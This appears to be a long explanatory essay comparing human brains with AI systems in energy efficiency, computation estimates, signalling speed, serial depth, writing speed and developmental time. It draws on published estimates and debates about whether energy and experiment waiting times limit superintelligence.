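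The archaeological record makes the date doubtful. The oldest widely accepted traces of fire in a human shelter are about a million years old, and clear signs that people could make fire are much more recent. Cooking was also not the only way to save time. Katherine Zink and Daniel Lieberman found in 2016 that a diet of one-third meat took about 17% less chewing than unprocessed raw plants if the meat was sliced and the roots were pounded.

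The most direct evidence contradicts the premise of the expensive-tissue hypothesis. In 2016 Herman Pontzer and colleagues measured how much energy people and apes use in daily life. After adjusting for body size, they found that humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos. This is more than the extra brain tissue needs, and much of the difference comes from a higher resting rate. Human ancestors seem to have met their brains' energy needs mainly by obtaining and burning more food.

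Energy needs therefore made larger brains harder to sustain, but not impossible. A brain twice as large would need another 20 watts, or about 410 kilocalories a day, which is a sixth more food for an adult who eats 2,500. That would be a serious burden when food is scarce, especially for a child, whose brain can take up to half of the body's resting energy. In a rich country today, it would hardly be noticeable. Better nutrition may already have made brains slightly larger. Researchers on the Framingham Heart Study in Massachusetts reported in 2024 that people born in the 1970s had about 6.6% more space inside the skull than people born in the 1930s, although they were also somewhat taller.

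For most of the past two million years, energy probably came closer to limiting brain size than the width of the pelvis did. Brains grew as diets improved and energy use rose, and the synapse measurements suggest that saving energy mattered. But tools, hunting and cooperation also improved over this period, which could have made intelligence more useful as well as making food easier to get. How much brains would have grown if food had become more plentiful and nothing else had changed cannot be determined from this evidence.

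### What a gigawatt buys

The largest AI data centres operating in 2026 draw close to one gigawatt, or a billion watts, which is enough to power about 50 million human brains at 20 watts each. To work out how much thinking such a data centre could support, we also need to know how much computation a brain does.

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Carlsmith estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain on any task, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

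Carlsmith gave most weight to a count of the signals passing through synapses. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He judged that synaptic learning and other kinds of signalling in the brain probably would not add much to the total.

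Carlsmith also compared parts of the brain with programs that do similar work. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about a billion FLOP per picture, and people recognise about ten pictures a second. He had to guess what share of the visual cortex does this job and how much better the cortex is at it than the network. His middle guesses, which he called "very made-up", imply between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the whole brain. Estimates based on networks that imitate the retina were higher, between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰.

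Nvidia's B200 chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Including its share of the power for networking, cooling and other equipment, each chip uses roughly 2 kilowatts. A one-gigawatt site could therefore run about 500,000 of them, with a combined peak of 1.25 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. The number of brains this equals depends almost entirely on which estimate of the brain's computing power is right.

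| FLOP per second to match one brain | Brains matched by a one-gigawatt site | Power per brain matched |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 125 million | 8 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.25 million | 800 watts |
| 10¹⁷ | 12,500 | 80 kilowatts |
| 10²¹ | about 1 | 800 megawatts |

On Carlsmith's central estimate of the computation needed to match a brain, the data centre equals 1.25 million brains, about a fortieth of the number it could power, so its chips would be about 40 times less energy-efficient than neurons. On the lowest estimate, chips are already more efficient. The highest estimate would follow if imitating a neuron takes a network as large as the one Beniaguev, Segev and London trained, and the whole data centre would then equal one brain.

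These are peak figures, and chips often reach only a third or a half of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Moving data also takes a lot of energy. On a modern chip, adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (20 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching them from memory can take 64,000 times as much, according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. *Beyond scaling*, a 2026 paper on how brains reorganise as they grow, points out that standard language models compare each token with every other, so the computation required grows with the square of the length of the text. Wiring also takes up a larger share of the volume in larger brains.

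If the site ran a million separate systems, the number of brains matched would measure how many copies it could run. The capability of a single system would depend on whether developers could pool all that computation in one mind. If they could, and capability followed the logarithmic curve assumed earlier, 1.25 million brains' worth of computation would equal about 11 successive multiplications by 3.5, the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain volume. Even if the difference in resources produced only a tenth of the capability gap between chimpanzees and humans, one gigawatt would add roughly another gap of the same size. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, it would add about three-quarters of that gap.

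### Energy per answer

AI companies train a model once and then use it millions of times, so training and use need separate comparisons. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours of processor time on chips that draw up to 700 watts. At full power, that is about 22 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, about 6,000 times less.

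Answering a question takes much less energy than training a model. In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds. A person's brain alone would use more energy than the model if writing the same reply took several minutes.

Models can use far more energy than they do on the median prompt when they process long inputs, reason at length, or work for hours on a task. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, estimated in 2025 that a query with 100,000 tokens of input could use about 40 watt-hours, which is as much as a brain uses in two hours. A fast reader would need about five hours to read that much text. On some written tasks, running a model already takes a similar amount of energy to what a person's brain uses, although the quality of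 the work may differ.

### The Landauer limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that used all of its 20 watts to erase bits at this limit could erase about 7 × 10²¹ a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain cannot be doing the equivalent of more than about that many FLOP per second. This is one reason Carlsmith thought a requirement above 10²¹ FLOP per second was unlikely.

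Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022) argues that the brain is close to the practical limit of energy efficiency. Landauer's figure is for a single erasure with no allowance for errors, and real devices need more energy to keep random heat from flipping their bits and to send signals along wires. Cannell estimates that the brain's wiring uses no more than about ten times the minimum energy for signalling, given the brain's layout. Chips have more room to improve, since he estimates that the transistors in a 2021 processor used about a hundred times the minimum energy at which they could work even semi-reliably. If he is right, engineers may match the brain's efficiency but could not go far beyond it with conventional hardware.

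Levy and Calvert seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times as much energy as the physical ideal. Much of the disagreement is over what the brain computes. By Lennie's figures, a spike uses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules and gets through to some 8,750 synapses. That is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each signal that arrives, several million times the Landauer limit for one bit. But a synapse also multiplies the signal by its own strength, and doing that precisely with noisy parts requires many ions.

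A standard rule for analogue circuits puts the minimum energy at about 8kT times the signal-to-noise ratio, which quadruples with every extra bit of precision. At 8 bits the minimum is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, and the brain is within a factor of ten of it, which is close to Cannell's conclusion. At the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues measured in rat synapses, the minimum is about a hundred times lower, and the brain is about a thousand times above it. On Lennie's assumptions, synapses also fail to pass on about half of the spikes they receive, so a single signal is probably even less precise. The rule is only a rough guide to living cells, but it suggests that Cannell's case depends on synapses being more precise than they appear to be.

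His limit for wiring is also open to challenge. Light in a modern optical fibre travels about 15 kilometres before losing half its energy, so there is no universal minimum energy for each nanometre a signal travels. Fibres are too thick to replace the brain's axons at the same density, which is why Cannell's qualification about the layout matters, but data centres don't have this space constraint. In theory, engineers could also avoid Landauer's limit by designing computers that never erase information, although nobody has built a useful one.

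Energy efficiency matters little if AI can use more power. In the discussion of *Brain Efficiency*, one reader compared brains to birds, which use less energy per mile than planes but cannot match their speed. Another pointed out that $2,000 a year for the electricity of a human-level system would be trivial. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the same point in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* A server that used a thousand times as much power as the brain would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $2 an hour, less than the minimum wage in most rich countries. Cannell's limit affects how cheaply AI can run and how much AI a fixed power supply can support.

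### Whether energy rules out superintelligence

Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan argue in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) that energy requirements make superintelligence highly unlikely with current computer designs. They reason that computers are orders of magnitude less efficient than brains, that a superintelligence would have to do more than a brain does, and that it would have to outperform a large population, because human achievements come from societies. Multiplying these factors gives an energy requirement greater than the supply of a highly industrialised country.

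On Carlsmith's central estimate, matching one brain takes about 800 watts, so a gigawatt would match more than a million people. Matching all eight billion would take about 6.4 terawatts, nearly twice the world's average electricity consumption. Stiefel and Coggan's conclusion would then follow only if a superintelligence had to reproduce the thinking of most of humanity at once. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ FLOP per second instead, even a million people would require 80 gigawatts, and the argument would be much stronger.

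The population factor is the weakest. A system can learn physics by reading what physicists wrote, without repeating all of their thinking. Most of what billions of brains do at any moment, such as controlling bodies and recognising faces, is also irrelevant to any given problem. The first factor also looks weaker than it did in 2023, since the figures for ordinary prompts show that a computer can produce some kinds of written work with less energy than a brain uses. However, those prompts mostly ask for things that people already know how to do, so the figures are of little use for estimating the energy needed to go well beyond human ability.

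### Power and chip supply

AI's energy use is limited by how quickly companies can obtain electricity and chips. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. A one-gigawatt site running all year uses nearly 9 terawatt-hours. Utilities can take years to connect a new site to the grid, so some developers install their own gas turbines, which also have long waiting lists.

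The recent growth in AI training compute cannot continue for long at the current rate of improvement in energy efficiency. Training compute grows fourfold each year, but Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by only about 40% a year. If runs stay the same length, the power they require must therefore grow by a factor of 4 / 1.4, or nearly threefold, each year. Starting from one gigawatt, the power required would reach about 23 gigawatts after three years and 190 after five, which is around 40% of average electricity consumption in the United States.

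In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023. They found that power and chip manufacturing were the tightest constraints. A one-gigawatt site running B200 chips at peak speed would need about five years to finish such a run, so developers would have to build much larger sites, link several sites or wait for better chips.

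Chips depend on an unusually narrow supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced AI processors, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the fast memory that sits beside them. New factories take years to build and cost tens of billions of dollars. Developers who have secured electricity for a gigawatt site still need about half a million processors and their memory.

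## Signalling speed in neurons and chips

Transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, which appears to be AI's largest advantage over the brain, but current AI models turn only a little of that speed into faster thinking. In 2026 they write roughly ten to twenty times faster than a person reads, and a few hundred times faster on specialised chips. Faster thinking helps less in the many kinds of work where people spend more time waiting for results than thinking.

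### Firing and recovery

When a neuron fires, the channels that let sodium in close after about a millisecond and stay shut for roughly another millisecond. The neuron can't fire again until they recover. Some neurons in the hearing pathway and the cerebellum can still fire several hundred times a second, but Lennie estimates that limited energy keeps the average in the cortex to about one spike a second or less.

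Passing a signal to the next neuron takes longer than the spike does. Sam Wang's *Speed Limits in Mammalian Brains* (2004) estimates that spikes and chemical transmission at a synapse take about 1 millisecond, and that the voltage change they cause in the receiving neuron lasts 10 to 100 milliseconds. The receiving neuron fires as soon as its combined inputs reach a threshold, without waiting for the voltage change to finish, so a step between neighbouring neurons probably takes 5 to 10 milliseconds. Signals that cross the brain take another 10 to 200 milliseconds.

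### The hundred-step rule

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that the slowness of neurons limits how many steps the brain can take in sequence. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. Neurons take a few milliseconds per step, so the brain does this in about a hundred sequential steps. The best AI programs of the 1980s needed millions of steps for such tasks and were far less general, according to *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, a later paper from Feldman's group. A theory of how the brain recognises a face must therefore be wrong if it requires a thousand steps in sequence, however well it works on a computer.

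Experiments on vision fit the rule. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and colleagues flashed photographs at people and recorded their brains' electrical activity. Within about 150 milliseconds, the activity differed according to whether the picture contained an animal. Signals have to pass through roughly ten stages of neurons in that time, which leaves about 15 milliseconds for each.

The rule limits serial depth, the number of steps that can happen one after another in a given time, but not parallel work, and the brain makes up for its short sequences with billions of neurons working at once. Yudkowsky uses chess to show how well this can work. Garry Kasparov examined about two moves a second when he played IBM's computer Deep Blue, which examined two billion by Yudkowsky's account and about 200 million by IBM's. Yet Kasparov lost the 1997 match by only a single point. Years of practice had evidently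 taught his brain to recognise good positions without searching for them.

Thinking for longer allows a longer sequence of neural steps. An hour is long enough for about 360,000 steps, but a single processor core completes that many in about a ten-thousandth of a second.

### Why larger brains are slower

The often-quoted top speed of 120 metres per second applies to thick nerve fibres that serve the muscles and the sense of body position. Most fibres inside the brain are far thinner and slower. Signals in the thinnest travel at a metre per second or less and can take more than a tenth of a second to cross from one side of the brain to the other.

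A fibre can carry signals faster if it is thicker or wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation that makes the spike jump between gaps in the wrapping. In bare fibres, speed grows with the square root of width, so doubling the width adds about 40% to the speed, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. In insulated fibres, speed grows in direct proportion to width. For a given length, a fibre's volume grows with the square of its width, so doubling the speed takes four times the space in an insulated fibre and sixteen times in a bare one. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* notes that thick, well-insulated fibres also use more energy, even when idle.

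*Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling* (Wang, Shultz and colleagues, 2008) compared white matter, the tissue that holds the brain's long fibres, in mammals from shrews to whales. Small brains contain mostly thin, bare fibres. Larger brains have a higher share of wide, insulated fibres, and the fastest of these can carry a signal across the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds even in a large animal. Most fibres stay about as thin in big brains as in small ones, so large brains have a few fast connections and many slow ones. *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness* concludes that the remaining fibres do not thicken enough to make up for the longer distances between the two hemispheres.

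A simple model shows why thickening all of them would not work. White matter already takes up 48% of the human cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, against about a third in small primates, according to *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*. Suppose that the number of neurons grows by a factor n and that every fibre thickens enough to keep its delay the same. If the cerebrum becomes L times as long, each fibre has to be L times as long and L times as wide, so its volume grows by L³, the same factor as the cerebrum itself. Calling that factor V gives

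V = 0.52n + 0.48nV, or V = 0.52n / (1 − 0.48n).

With a quarter more neurons, the cerebrum would have to be 63% larger. With twice as many, it would have to be 26 times larger, and beyond 2.08 times as many no size would work, because the extra wiring increases distances faster than thicker fibres can compensate. The model exaggerates by treating all white matter as fast, insulated fibre, but it explains why real brains have fewer connections and longer delays instead. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* found that larger primate brains, including ours, have proportionally fewer long-range connections, and that signals between regions take longer routes.

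Packing neurons more tightly would shorten the fibres between them, but there is a limit to how thin those fibres can be. The channels that produce spikes sometimes open at random. Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that a fibre narrower than 150 to 200 nanometres has so few channels that one accidental opening can set off a false spike. They estimated that the thinnest fibres in the brain already produce about six false spikes a second, and that slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred.

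The human brain has 3.4 times the volume of a chimpanzee's, so distances within it are about 50% longer. Human ancestors became more intelligent even though signals took longer to cross their growing brains. Delay was therefore a drawback of growth but did not prevent it, at least up to the present size. Some of the delay may even be useful. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* suggests that long conduction times in large brains may be more than "a necessary evil". For instance, a network whose fibres have different delays can respond to sounds that arrive in a particular order.

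It is also not clear that people with faster connections think better. Scientific American describes two studies from 2009. One linked higher IQ to shorter paths between brain areas, and the other linked faster communication to better working memory in 29 people. In 2018, Kruschwitz and colleagues looked again for the link between IQ and short paths in about 1,100 people and did not find it.

### Delay inside computers

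Bostrom used signalling speed to compare how large a brain and a computer could be while still working as a unit. If a signal must travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds, a brain with fibres that conduct at 120 metres per second could be about 60 centimetres across, with about 80 times the volume of ours. Under the same limit, an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet. The figure for the brain overstates its feasible size, since a brain wired throughout with the fastest fibres would consist mostly of wiring.

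His comparison holds the delay fixed at what a brain can tolerate, but chips work much faster, so they lose more cycles to the same delay. A processor running at 2 gigahertz completes a cycle in half a nanosecond, during which light in an optical fibre travels 10 centimetres. A message from one end of a 100-metre data hall to the other therefore takes at least 1,000 cycles. A brain-wide signal that takes 10 milliseconds lasts only two firing intervals of a neuron at 200 spikes a second. Relative to their working speed, chips in a data centre are much further apart than neurons in a skull, and models spread over many racks are slowed by their size, as large brains are.

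### Ten bits a second

The brain's slow steps are probably part of why human behaviour is slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that people take in information, decide and act at about 10 bits per second, while their senses collect about a billion bits per second. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. They estimated a person's rate from the number of different outcomes the person could have produced in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task.

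An expert typist copying a manuscript writes 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Slow fingers might limit typing speed, so Zheng and Meister also looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record holder took 5.5 seconds to memorise one, a rate of 12 bits a second with almost no movement. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards comes to 18 bits a second.

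Zheng and Meister attribute part of the brain's slowness to its thinking about only one thing at a time. The eye sends a million signals to the brain in parallel, but people can follow only one conversation at a party, and chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one by one. They suggest that this limit goes back to the earliest nervous systems, which steered an animal that could be in only one place at a time.

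Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second is rough. Their table ranges from 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, and speech in 17 languages averages 39. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. On their account, movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Zheng and Meister's method leaves much of this out. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the method counts pressing a different key as information, but not pressing the same key slightly harder.

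Using the rate as a measure of intelligence is a more serious problem, because the rate doesn't measure how much thought goes into each choice. A grandmaster who thinks for three minutes and then chooses one of 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or 0.03 bits a second. A program that picks moves at random can produce the same 5 bits in a microsecond.

By this measure, machines are already far ahead. A token of English is about four characters, or 4 bits by the count used for the typist, so a model that writes 50 tokens a second produces 200 bits a second, and one that writes 1,000 produces 4,000. Zheng and Meister expect machines to reach kilobits per second, and imagine roads redesigned for them once people stop driving. Developers can also have one model follow several lines of reasoning at once and choose among the answers, which Zheng and Meister say would give a chess player a powerful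 advantage.

### The transistor comparison

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a much larger figure for the possible speed of a machine mind. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they note that transistors switch billions of times a second, while by their account even the fastest neurons fire only a hundred times. If it took a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one spike, a digital brain could still think 10,000 times faster than a human, because

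10⁹ operations per second / (10³ operations per spike × 10² spikes per second) = 10⁴.

Some neurons fire faster than that, but correcting for this would reduce the answer by only a small factor. The important assumption is that each neuron has its own circuit. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine hundreds of transistors representing the state of a single neuron, with hard-wired rules that determine which neurons fire next. They exclude the computation that decides whether a neuron fires, although they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand sequential steps. They present the result as what physics allows, not as a prediction.

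Physics seems to allow a mind to run at 10,000 times the brain's speed. A signal that takes 10 milliseconds to cross the brain would then have to arrive in 1 microsecond, and light in a fibre travels 200 metres in that time. On Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, one such mind would draw about 8 megawatts, which a large data centre could supply.

Current AI models instead use the same arithmetic circuits to process one part of the network after another. Assuming two operations per parameter, the largest Llama 3.1 model needs about 800 billion operations per token. At 50 tokens a second, a chip with a 2-gigahertz clock goes through 40 million cycles per token. Operations that must run in sequence take up only a small part of those cycles, and much of the rest is spent moving data.

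Counting the model's layers gives a fairer comparison with the hundred-step rule. Llama 3.1's largest version passes each token through 126 layers in sequence, so at 50 tokens a second it runs 6,300 layers a second, about 60 times the brain's hundred steps. But a neuron may do more than a layer. Beniaguev, Segev and London needed five to eight layers to imitate one cortical neuron, and on that basis the model would be only 8 to 13 times faster than the brain. Both ratios are very rough, but they are far below 10,000.

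### How fast AI models write

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services, measures how many tokens per second a customer receives. In early 2026 the largest commercial models usually delivered about 50 to 120. Faster service cost more. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that ran up to 2.5 times faster at six times the price. Providers can speed up each conversation by letting fewer customers share a chip, which raises the cost per customer.

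Cerebras makes specialised processors the size of a dinner plate, each with 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip itself. They read this memory more than 2,000 times faster than Nvidia's B200 reads the memory beside its processor. This removes much of the delay in fetching parameters, but a large model needs many of these chips. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, on Cerebras hardware and reported a speed of more than 1,000 tokens a second. In 2025 Artificial Analysis measured about 2,500 tokens a second for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Cerebras chips. That model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token.

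The human figures below assume that a token is three-quarters of a word.

| Activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Person composing text at a keyboard | 19 | 0.4 |
| Expert typist copying text | 120 | 2.7 |
| Person narrating aloud | 160 | 3.6 |
| Person reading silently | about 240 | 5.3 |
| Large AI model, ordinary service, early 2026 | 2,250 to 5,400 | 50 to 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras chips | over 45,000 | over 1,000 |
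| Llama 4 Maverick on Cerebras chips | about 112,000 | about 2,500 |

The figure for composing comes from a 1999 experiment by Clare-Marie Karat and colleagues, and it includes pauses for thought. Many AI models, by contrast, write thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning before an answer appears, so a customer may wait minutes for a model that writes 100 tokens a second.

Language models read faster than they write because all of a document's tokens are available from the start and can be processed largely in parallel. They can usually read in under a minute what would take a person five hours.

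The fastest models on sale in 2026 were usually not the most capable. Codex-Spark is a smaller version of another model, and Maverick gets much of its speed from using only a small part of its network for each token.

### What serial depth is good for

A model's layers limit its serial depth, much as slow neurons limit a person's. A model with 126 layers can carry out only so many dependent steps before it must produce a token. If a problem takes more steps, the model has to write out intermediate results and read them back, which is one reason models solve harder mathematical problems when they reason at length before answering. Faster output allows longer chains of reasoning in the same time.

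Yudkowsky thinks this kind of depth makes time valuable. Nobody could have invented the jet aircraft at the same time as the internal combustion engine, because some discoveries have to come before others. He thinks Intel could have afforded to double its research staff to produce new generations of chips twice as fast. It didn't, and he infers that its most valuable discoveries had to build on one another. He also cites a 1999 game in which Kasparov took four months to beat more than 50,000 people playing together over the internet, coordinated by four young chess stars. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading their discussion forum, which weakens the example.

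Computers can carry out far longer sequences of steps than people can. Yudkowsky calculates that if humans had talked nonstop for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, the longest chain of replies would contain about 10¹² remarks. A 2013 processor performs about 10¹⁴ sequential operations a day. But a remark can contain an insight, while a processor operation is a single sum, so the comparison illustrates how many sequential steps are available without showing that anyone can use them.

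He also gives the main reason to doubt that depth brings understanding. Some people never manage to learn linear algebra. With unlimited time and patience, they could simulate John von Neumann by hand, following rules on an endless paper tape, but they still wouldn't understand linear algebra, because nothing in their own brain would represent it. Speed lets a mind do more of what it can already do, which can help a great deal in a game with fixed rules. Chess programs play better when given more time for each move, though the gain from each doubling shrinks as the time grows.

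### Waiting for experiments

Fast thinking is less useful if each thought has to wait for a result. A project's total speed depends on w, the share of its time that goes to waiting, and k, the factor by which thinking speeds up. If the project originally took one unit of time, the waiting still takes w and the thinking now takes (1 − w) / k, so the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w) / k).

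Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning in 1967 to show how little some programs gain from extra processors.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One tenth | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| One hundredth | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |

If waiting takes up a fraction w of a project done at human thinking speed, faster thinking can speed up the project by at most a factor of 1/w. When half of the project is waiting, a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a human finishes only slightly sooner than one that thinks 10 times faster. Developing a new drug is roughly such a project, since clinical trials take six or seven of the ten to fifteen years it usually needs. Pure mathematics involves almost no waiting.

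Yudkowsky sorts the sciences in a similar way. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, and he writes that doubling astronomers' thinking speed would only make them "twice as frustrated about telescope time as at present". But most laboratories close at night, from which he infers that thinking limits their researchers' progress. This doesn't quite follow, because cell cultures keep growing and chemical reactions keep running overnight, so researchers can still be waiting for results while their laboratory is closed.

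Faster thinking can also reduce the time spent waiting for experiments, because it leaves time to plan each one more carefully, replace some with simulations, or get more from existing data. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, thinking a hundred times faster makes the project about twice as fast. If better planning also halves the number of experiments, the project goes about 3.9 times as fast, so in this case better planning contributes about as much as faster thinking.

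Protein research is a useful test of how much abundant thinking can reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. In 2013 Yudkowsky suggested that molecular nanotechnology might follow very soon if a machine could predict the shapes of proteins by thought alone. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most single proteins nearly as accurately as laboratory methods. Biologists have used it widely since, and the design of new proteins has advanced, but six years later molecular nanotechnology of the kind he had in mind does not exist. AlphaFold also relied on earlier experiments, because it learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades.

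As a teenager, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers working faster as their chips got faster. By 2013 he thought hardware speed was unlikely to be a key factor in AI's continuing self-improvement, partly because he expected better algorithms to matter more, and partly because the speed of individual processors had hardly risen since 2004. He still thought that very fast thinking would arrive at some point, and that a fast mind would put its effort into getting faster tools.

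### Whether speed matters outside games

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* for the Knight First Amendment Institute, think that waiting takes up a large share of most consequential work. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because safety limits how quickly developers can move between rounds of road testing. Much of the knowledge in organisations is unwritten, so an AI system has to learn it on the job. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies will not and should not allow anyone to speed up without limit. They conclude that few real tasks resemble chess, where human limits matter so much that machines can far outperform people, and they expect AI to do little better than trained people even at forecasting and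 persuasion.

Part of their argument concerns adoption, which is separate from what a system can do. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers, but the delay did not make electric motors weaker. Similarly, a hospital might take ten years to use an answer that an AI system found in an hour, but that would not make the system less capable.

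Their point about experiments does apply to capability, and the formula supports it wherever w is large, but w varies greatly from one task to another. Writing software involves some waiting for tests to run, but a developer can run many at once and most finish in minutes. Proving theorems and analysing existing data involve even less waiting. Speed is also decisive when opponents act in real time. Organisers of matches between people and machines at the video game StarCraft have had to slow the machines down to a rate of actions that humans can sustain. Outside games, Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. High-speed automated trading is thought to have played a part, and regulators responded with new rules that halt trading automatically.

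## Decades of growing up and months of training

The human brain takes about 30 years to finish developing, while companies train the largest AI models in a few months. On Carlsmith's central estimate, training one of these models takes hundreds of times as much computation as a brain performs in 30 years. The model is also trained on tens of thousands of times as much text as a person reads or hears by adulthood. The human limit on learning time therefore doesn't apply to AI. But AI learns far less from each example than people do, so it needs much more text, and new text is getting scarce.

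### Pruning and rewiring into the thirties

A young child's neurons have far more synapses than an adult's. Experience strengthens some of them, and the brain removes many of the others in a process called pruning. In *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex*, Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues (2011) counted dendritic spines in the brains of people who had died at ages from birth to 91. Spines are small bumps on a neuron's branches that hold most of the synapses that make the neuron more likely to fire. In the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is heavily involved in planning and reasoning, children had two to three times as many spines per length of branch as adults. The number of spines kept falling through the twenties, although neuroscientists had generally thought that pruning finished in adolescence. *Postnatal development of layer III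 pyramidal cells*, a study of marmosets that draws on these results, estimates that spines in one group of human prefrontal neurons peak at about age three, so their pruning lasts more than 20 years.

Brain scans also show changes that continue into the early thirties. *Topological turning points across the human lifespan* (Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,216 scans of people aged zero to 90. The scans track the movement of water along nerve fibres, so researchers can use them to map the network of connections between brain regions. The team calculated 12 measures of how each network was organised and found that the overall trend changed direction at about ages 9, 32, 66 and 83. Between 9 and 32 the routes between distant regions grew shorter, and after 32 they began to lengthen again.

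Mousley and colleagues call the years from 9 to 32 adolescence, a misleading name for a trend in wiring that runs in one direction until 32. It doesn't mean that a 30-year-old thinks like a teenager. The study compared different people at each age instead of following the same people, and the exact turning points depend on how the researchers fitted their curves. They ran the analysis 968 times with different settings, and found a turning point at age 32 in 97 runs and at age 9 in 241. The evidence for a change around 30 is better than those counts suggest, because several individual measures also peaked or bottomed out between 29 and 31.

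Gene activity changes at a similar age. *A genomic lifespan program that reorganises the young adult brain* describes 269 samples of prefrontal cortex in which turning points in gene activity clustered in early adulthood, at an average age of 26 in men and 27.5 in women. A similar cluster appeared in mice at about five months, though in a different part of the brain. By this measure, a mouse's brain reaches early adulthood about 60 times sooner than a person's.

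### Energy and the pace of human neurons

One explanation for the long human childhood is that the brain takes energy the body would otherwise use to grow. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, used existing brain scans to calculate how much glucose the brain burns from birth to adulthood. Consumption peaked at about age five, according to the research news site PsyPost, whereas earlier estimates had put the brain's heaviest burden on the body at birth, when the brain is largest relative to body size. At age four, the brain's glucose use equaled 66% of the body's resting energy use, or 43% of the child's total daily energy needs. Children's bodies grew most slowly at the ages when their brains used the most glucose, and growth sped up again as the brain's demand fell.

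This is good evidence about why children stay small for so long, but it explains less well why the brain matures so slowly. The brain's demand for energy falls long before pruning ends, and even well-fed children need more than 20 years to finish pruning.

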